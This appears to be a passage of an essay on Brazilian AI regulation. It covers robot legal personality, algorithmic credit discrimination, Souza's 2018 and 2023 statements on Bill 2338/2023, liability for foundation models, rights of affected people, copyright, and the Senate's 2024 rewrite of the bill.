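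The part on robots responds to the European Parliament's 2017 recommendation to consider a form of legal personality for autonomous robots. A legal person, such as a company or foundation, can own property, sign contracts and owe debts. The proposal's main purpose was to compensate victims. When a robot injures someone, the manufacturer, the programmer and the company that uses the robot to serve customers can each blame the others. A robot with its own assets could pay the victim directly.

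The four authors first explained why a robot might need different rules from other machines, following the American law professor Ryan Calo. Robots have bodies and can cause physical injuries. They adapt to their surroundings, so they may behave in ways their programmers did not foresee. People also respond to them socially, especially if they look human. Jack Balkin, another American law professor, replied to Calo that people let a machine replace a person in one task, such as driving a car or booking a haircut, rather than simply mistaking it for a human.

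Doneda and colleagues doubted that legal personality for robots was the only or best way to compensate victims. They asked who would manage a robot's assets and whether broad insurance might protect victims more efficiently. The objection is strong because a robot has no money unless its owner or manufacturer provides it. Insurance would draw on the same companies' money without creating a new kind of legal person, and the Parliament's resolution also mentioned an insurance scheme. Personality could leave victims worse off if a company's liability were limited to what it had put into the robot's fund.

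They did not reject the idea altogether. They called it a serious prospect and wanted lawyers to think about what it would mean apart from compensation. Among other things, they asked whether a patient should have a right to refuse care from a robot, and whether the legal status of robots might change as that of animals had in France and Portugal, where the law had recently begun to treat animals as sentient beings.

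### Automated decisions and data ethics

The article also deals with software that makes decisions about people's credit, jobs and public services. It gives several examples of how such software can discriminate:

- A credit model relies heavily on addresses. Someone who earns more than her neighbours in a poor district gets a bad score, even though the model is accurate on average.
- The German credit agency SCHUFA marked people down for asking to see their own data, because people who asked were more likely to default. German legislators banned the practice in 2009.
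- An American credit card company cut a black businessman's limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because he had used shops whose other customers had poor credit histories.

Such cases are hard for liability law because the company may not have intended to discriminate, and the customer may never learn which data the company used. The authors thought that data protection rules would help but that AI also needed ethical principles.

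They turned to data ethics, drawing mainly on the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The field studies the moral problems raised by data, algorithms and the practices of the people who work with them. They argued that companies should adopt ethical frameworks to complement the law. A framework could guide a company when the law gave no simple answer to a conflict of interests, or when the company could do more than the law required. It could also serve as an early version of a later legal standard, an idea they credited to the French data protection authority.

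Such a framework might have led SCHUFA to drop its rule before legislators acted. But a rejected borrower cannot enforce a company's private principles or claim compensation under them. The article also recommends ethics as good for a company's reputation, and Facebook was one of the companies that would have written its own framework. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, although the authors did not propose replacing law with ethics. They also warned that AI could help people escape responsibility by blaming the system, which is another argument against making robots legally responsible.

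### The 2018 presentation to Congress

In *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, slides for the Chamber of Deputies in October 2018, Souza concentrated on existing Brazilian law. He listed the Consumer Protection Code and the Civil Code as sources of general liability rules, and the Marco Civil and the LGPD, which the president had signed two months earlier, as sources of specific ones. This list did not commit him to either strict or fault-based liability, since Brazilian law contains both.

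Souza quoted Article 19, the Marco Civil's court-order rule, but it fits AI less well than some of the other laws because it was written for harm caused by users' posts. When a chatbot produces a false accusation, it is doubtful that the company can call the text someone else's content.

He also said that the LGPD mostly governed how companies built their databases, but could affect the algorithm too. His examples were human review of automated decisions and the "right to explanation". In December 2018, a presidential measure then removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, and in 2019 the next president vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore it. Brazilians could still ask for a review, but a machine could perform it.

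One slide listed themes from other countries' AI strategies, including investment, visas for foreign researchers, greater transparency from foreign companies and a liability regime that balanced innovation and protection. Souza was summarising an international debate, and the slides do not show where he would have set that balance. He did argue that regulation could direct AI towards social benefits, but only if a discussion of ethics accompanied it.

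### The 2023 Senate testimony

By October 2023 Congress had a detailed proposal, Bill 2338/2023, which sorted AI systems by risk, gave rights to the people they affected and set rules on liability. A temporary Senate committee held public hearings on it, and Souza spoke by video on 26 October.

According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he spoke to the senators as a consultant for the trade association Abranet, which he said had more than 400 members, including access providers, payment companies and content providers. His testimony is therefore evidence of Abranet's position, and only indirectly of his own.

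Souza praised the jurists' draft but argued that AI is not a sector, because retailers, logistics firms and manufacturers would all use it. He said a company without AI would soon seem as strange as one that was not on the internet. If he was right, a law on AI would regulate most of the economy. He did not derive a specific rule from this, but Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, came closer at the same hearing by arguing that the high risk lay in particular activities and not in whole fields such as health.

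He also asked for more coordination between the branches of government. The Senate was debating the bill, and the executive had published a national AI strategy. The data protection authority (ANPD) was consulting on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. The president of the Supreme Court wanted AI tools to make judges more efficient. Souza feared that Brazil would enter international negotiations without a view of its own, and suggested building one on sustainability, diversity and the country's experience of involving many groups in internet policy.

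### Who is responsible for a foundation model?

Souza's most important point for liability was that the bill's two roles, "supplier" and "operator", could not cover everyone who develops, trains, customises, sells and maintains AI. The bill defined a supplier as someone who develops an AI system to sell it or use it under their own name, and an operator as someone who uses a system in their own activities. He was particularly concerned about companies that make foundation models, the general models on which others build applications.

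Suppose an American developer releases a general language model. A Brazilian company trains it further on drug leaflets and sells it as an app that answers questions about medicines. A user asks how much of a drug to take, follows the answer and ends up in hospital because the dose was ten times too high.

The Brazilian company is clearly a supplier, since it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The American developer is harder to classify. It built most of the technology, but it did not make the app and may not know the app exists. A court could treat the model itself as an AI system and call the developer a second supplier, or it could decide that only the finished app is an AI system.

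If only the Brazilian company is responsible, the user has a local defendant, but the company may be too small to pay. It may also have had no way to find the fault, for instance if the original model often misread decimal points. If the developer is responsible too, the user is more likely to receive the money. But the developer would then be responsible for thousands of apps it did not design, including some whose makers used outdated leaflets or removed its safety warnings.

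Under strict liability, the court would still have to decide whose product had caused the injury. The problem Souza asked about arises under either kind of liability, and his main statement did not choose between them.

He named Stable Diffusion, GPT and Llama as examples, but they differ in ways that suggest even "foundation-model developer" may be too broad a category. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion or Llama and alter it. Customers normally reached GPT through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could cut off a dangerous app. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Llama had much less control once a model was on somebody else's computer.

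Souza contrasted the bill with the LGPD, which he thought handled roles well. That law distinguishes the controller, who decides how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. He did not propose equivalent roles for AI.

Adriana Rollo, who spoke for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, had criticised the same two definitions earlier that morning. Unlike Souza, she also attacked the bill's use of strict liability. She compared AI to a knife, whose manufacturer is not liable for a stabbing. The comparison fits someone who deliberately uses AI to commit fraud, but not the medicine app, which injured a person who was using it as intended.

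### Rights for "affected" people

Souza objected to the bill's phrase "person affected by artificial intelligence systems". He said it made contact with AI sound exceptional, although everyone would soon be "affected" many times a day. He preferred the approach of the LGPD, which uses the neutral term "data subject" for the person whose data a company holds.

Estela Aranha, an adviser on digital rights at the Ministry of Justice who had served on the commission of jurists, had defended these rights before Souza spoke. She argued that general principles were not enough and that people needed rights they could use. She said the European Union's AI Act could omit many such rights, including human review of automated decisions, because Europeans already had them under data protection law. Brazilians did not, so the AI bill had to create them. The removal of human review from the LGPD supports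 her on this point and weakens Souza's earlier reliance on existing law.

The rights she listed included knowing that one is dealing with AI, getting an explanation of a decision, contesting it and being free from discrimination. For example, she said workers whose pay and dismissal depend on an algorithm should be able to find out how much they will earn for a job, even if they are not formally employees.

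Senado Federal's transcript does not show Souza opposing any of these rights. He objected to the term for the people who hold them, which Congress could have changed while keeping every right. But his reasoning raises a practical difficulty, because if everyone is affected all day, a right to an explanation might apply to a spelling correction as well as to a dismissal. Marcela Mattiuzzo, of the competition and consumer law institute Ibrac, made this objection directly, saying the bill gave people the same rights whatever a system's level of risk.

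Aranha answered that everyone should have the rights, but that a company's obligations would depend on its system's effect. This is reasonable if the law makes the difference clear. Her example also shows that a neutral term could hide how differently an algorithm affects a worker who loses her income because of it and someone whose spelling it corrects.

### Copyright

In his closing remarks, Souza took up a question from a member of the public about artists whose work AI companies use without permission. He had just returned from the Internet Governance Forum in Japan, and he described two ideas from the debate there.

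One was a technical standard called "originator profile", which would identify where online content came from. It could help people recognise disinformation, and could also mark copyrighted works that generative AI was using. The other came from a Japanese minister, who divided generative AI into two phases. During training, a copyright exception would let developers use existing works. Copyright could become relevant again once the system produced something new, but an audio fault left a gap in the transcript here.

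Souza connected this with Article 42 of the bill, which he said needed deeper discussion. The article allowed automated copying by research and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries, under certain conditions. It did not cover ordinary AI companies, so it was much narrower than the Japanese approach. Souza did not recommend either approach, but said that Brazil could not stay out of the debate.

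### What has happened to the bill

The Senate rewrote the bill and approved it on 10 December 2024, almost 14 months after Souza's testimony. It then went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote in June 2026. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber's text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. The Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made.

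According to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still writing the report on the bill. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported later that month that Ribeiro had ruled out using the bill to offer incentives for data centres. On 25 August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as the bill's rapporteur. The Senate's version was then the latest that either house had approved.

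That version addresses Souza's concern about roles better than the original did. It replaces "supplier" and "operator" with developer, distributor and deployer, and gives developers of general-purpose systems separate duties, such as assessing the risks of their models. It also creates a national system for AI regulation, with the ANPD coordinating the regulators of individual sectors. This provides some of the coordination he wanted, although he had also been talking about Congress and the courts.

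The Senate's text keeps the phrase he disliked and extends it to affected "groups", but it does separate the rights by the importance of the decision. Everyone has a right to know when they are dealing with AI, while the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review apply to high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects. The text also requires developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, lets owners refuse that use and provides for payment.

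The liability rules changed the most:

| Issue | Original bill, 2023 | Senate version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Strict liability | The Consumer Protection Code, the Civil Code or another existing law decides |
| Other systems | The law presumes fault, and the company must disprove it | The same existing laws decide |
| Choosing the rule | Depends on the system's risk category | Courts also consider the system's autonomy and risk, and who is involved |
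| Proof | The victim of a system that is not high-risk does not have to prove fault | The judge shifts the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or the system makes proof too difficult |

In both versions, the Consumer Protection Code still protects consumers, so the person harmed by the medicine app could sue the Brazilian company under strict liability. The new roles make it easier to identify the American company as the model's developer, but they do not automatically make it liable for a defect in the app.

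The change matters more outside consumer law. Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk diagnostic system for its own use and loses money because the system fails. Under the original bill, the supplier would have been strictly liable. Under the Senate version, a court might have to decide whether the Civil Code's disputed rule on risky activities applies.

The Senate's reliance on existing codes resembles the approach in Souza's 2018 slides. It also addresses much of Rollo's criticism, since she had argued that these codes already offered enough remedies. Souza testified before the rewrite, so his testimony does not show whether he would prefer the new rules to the old ones.
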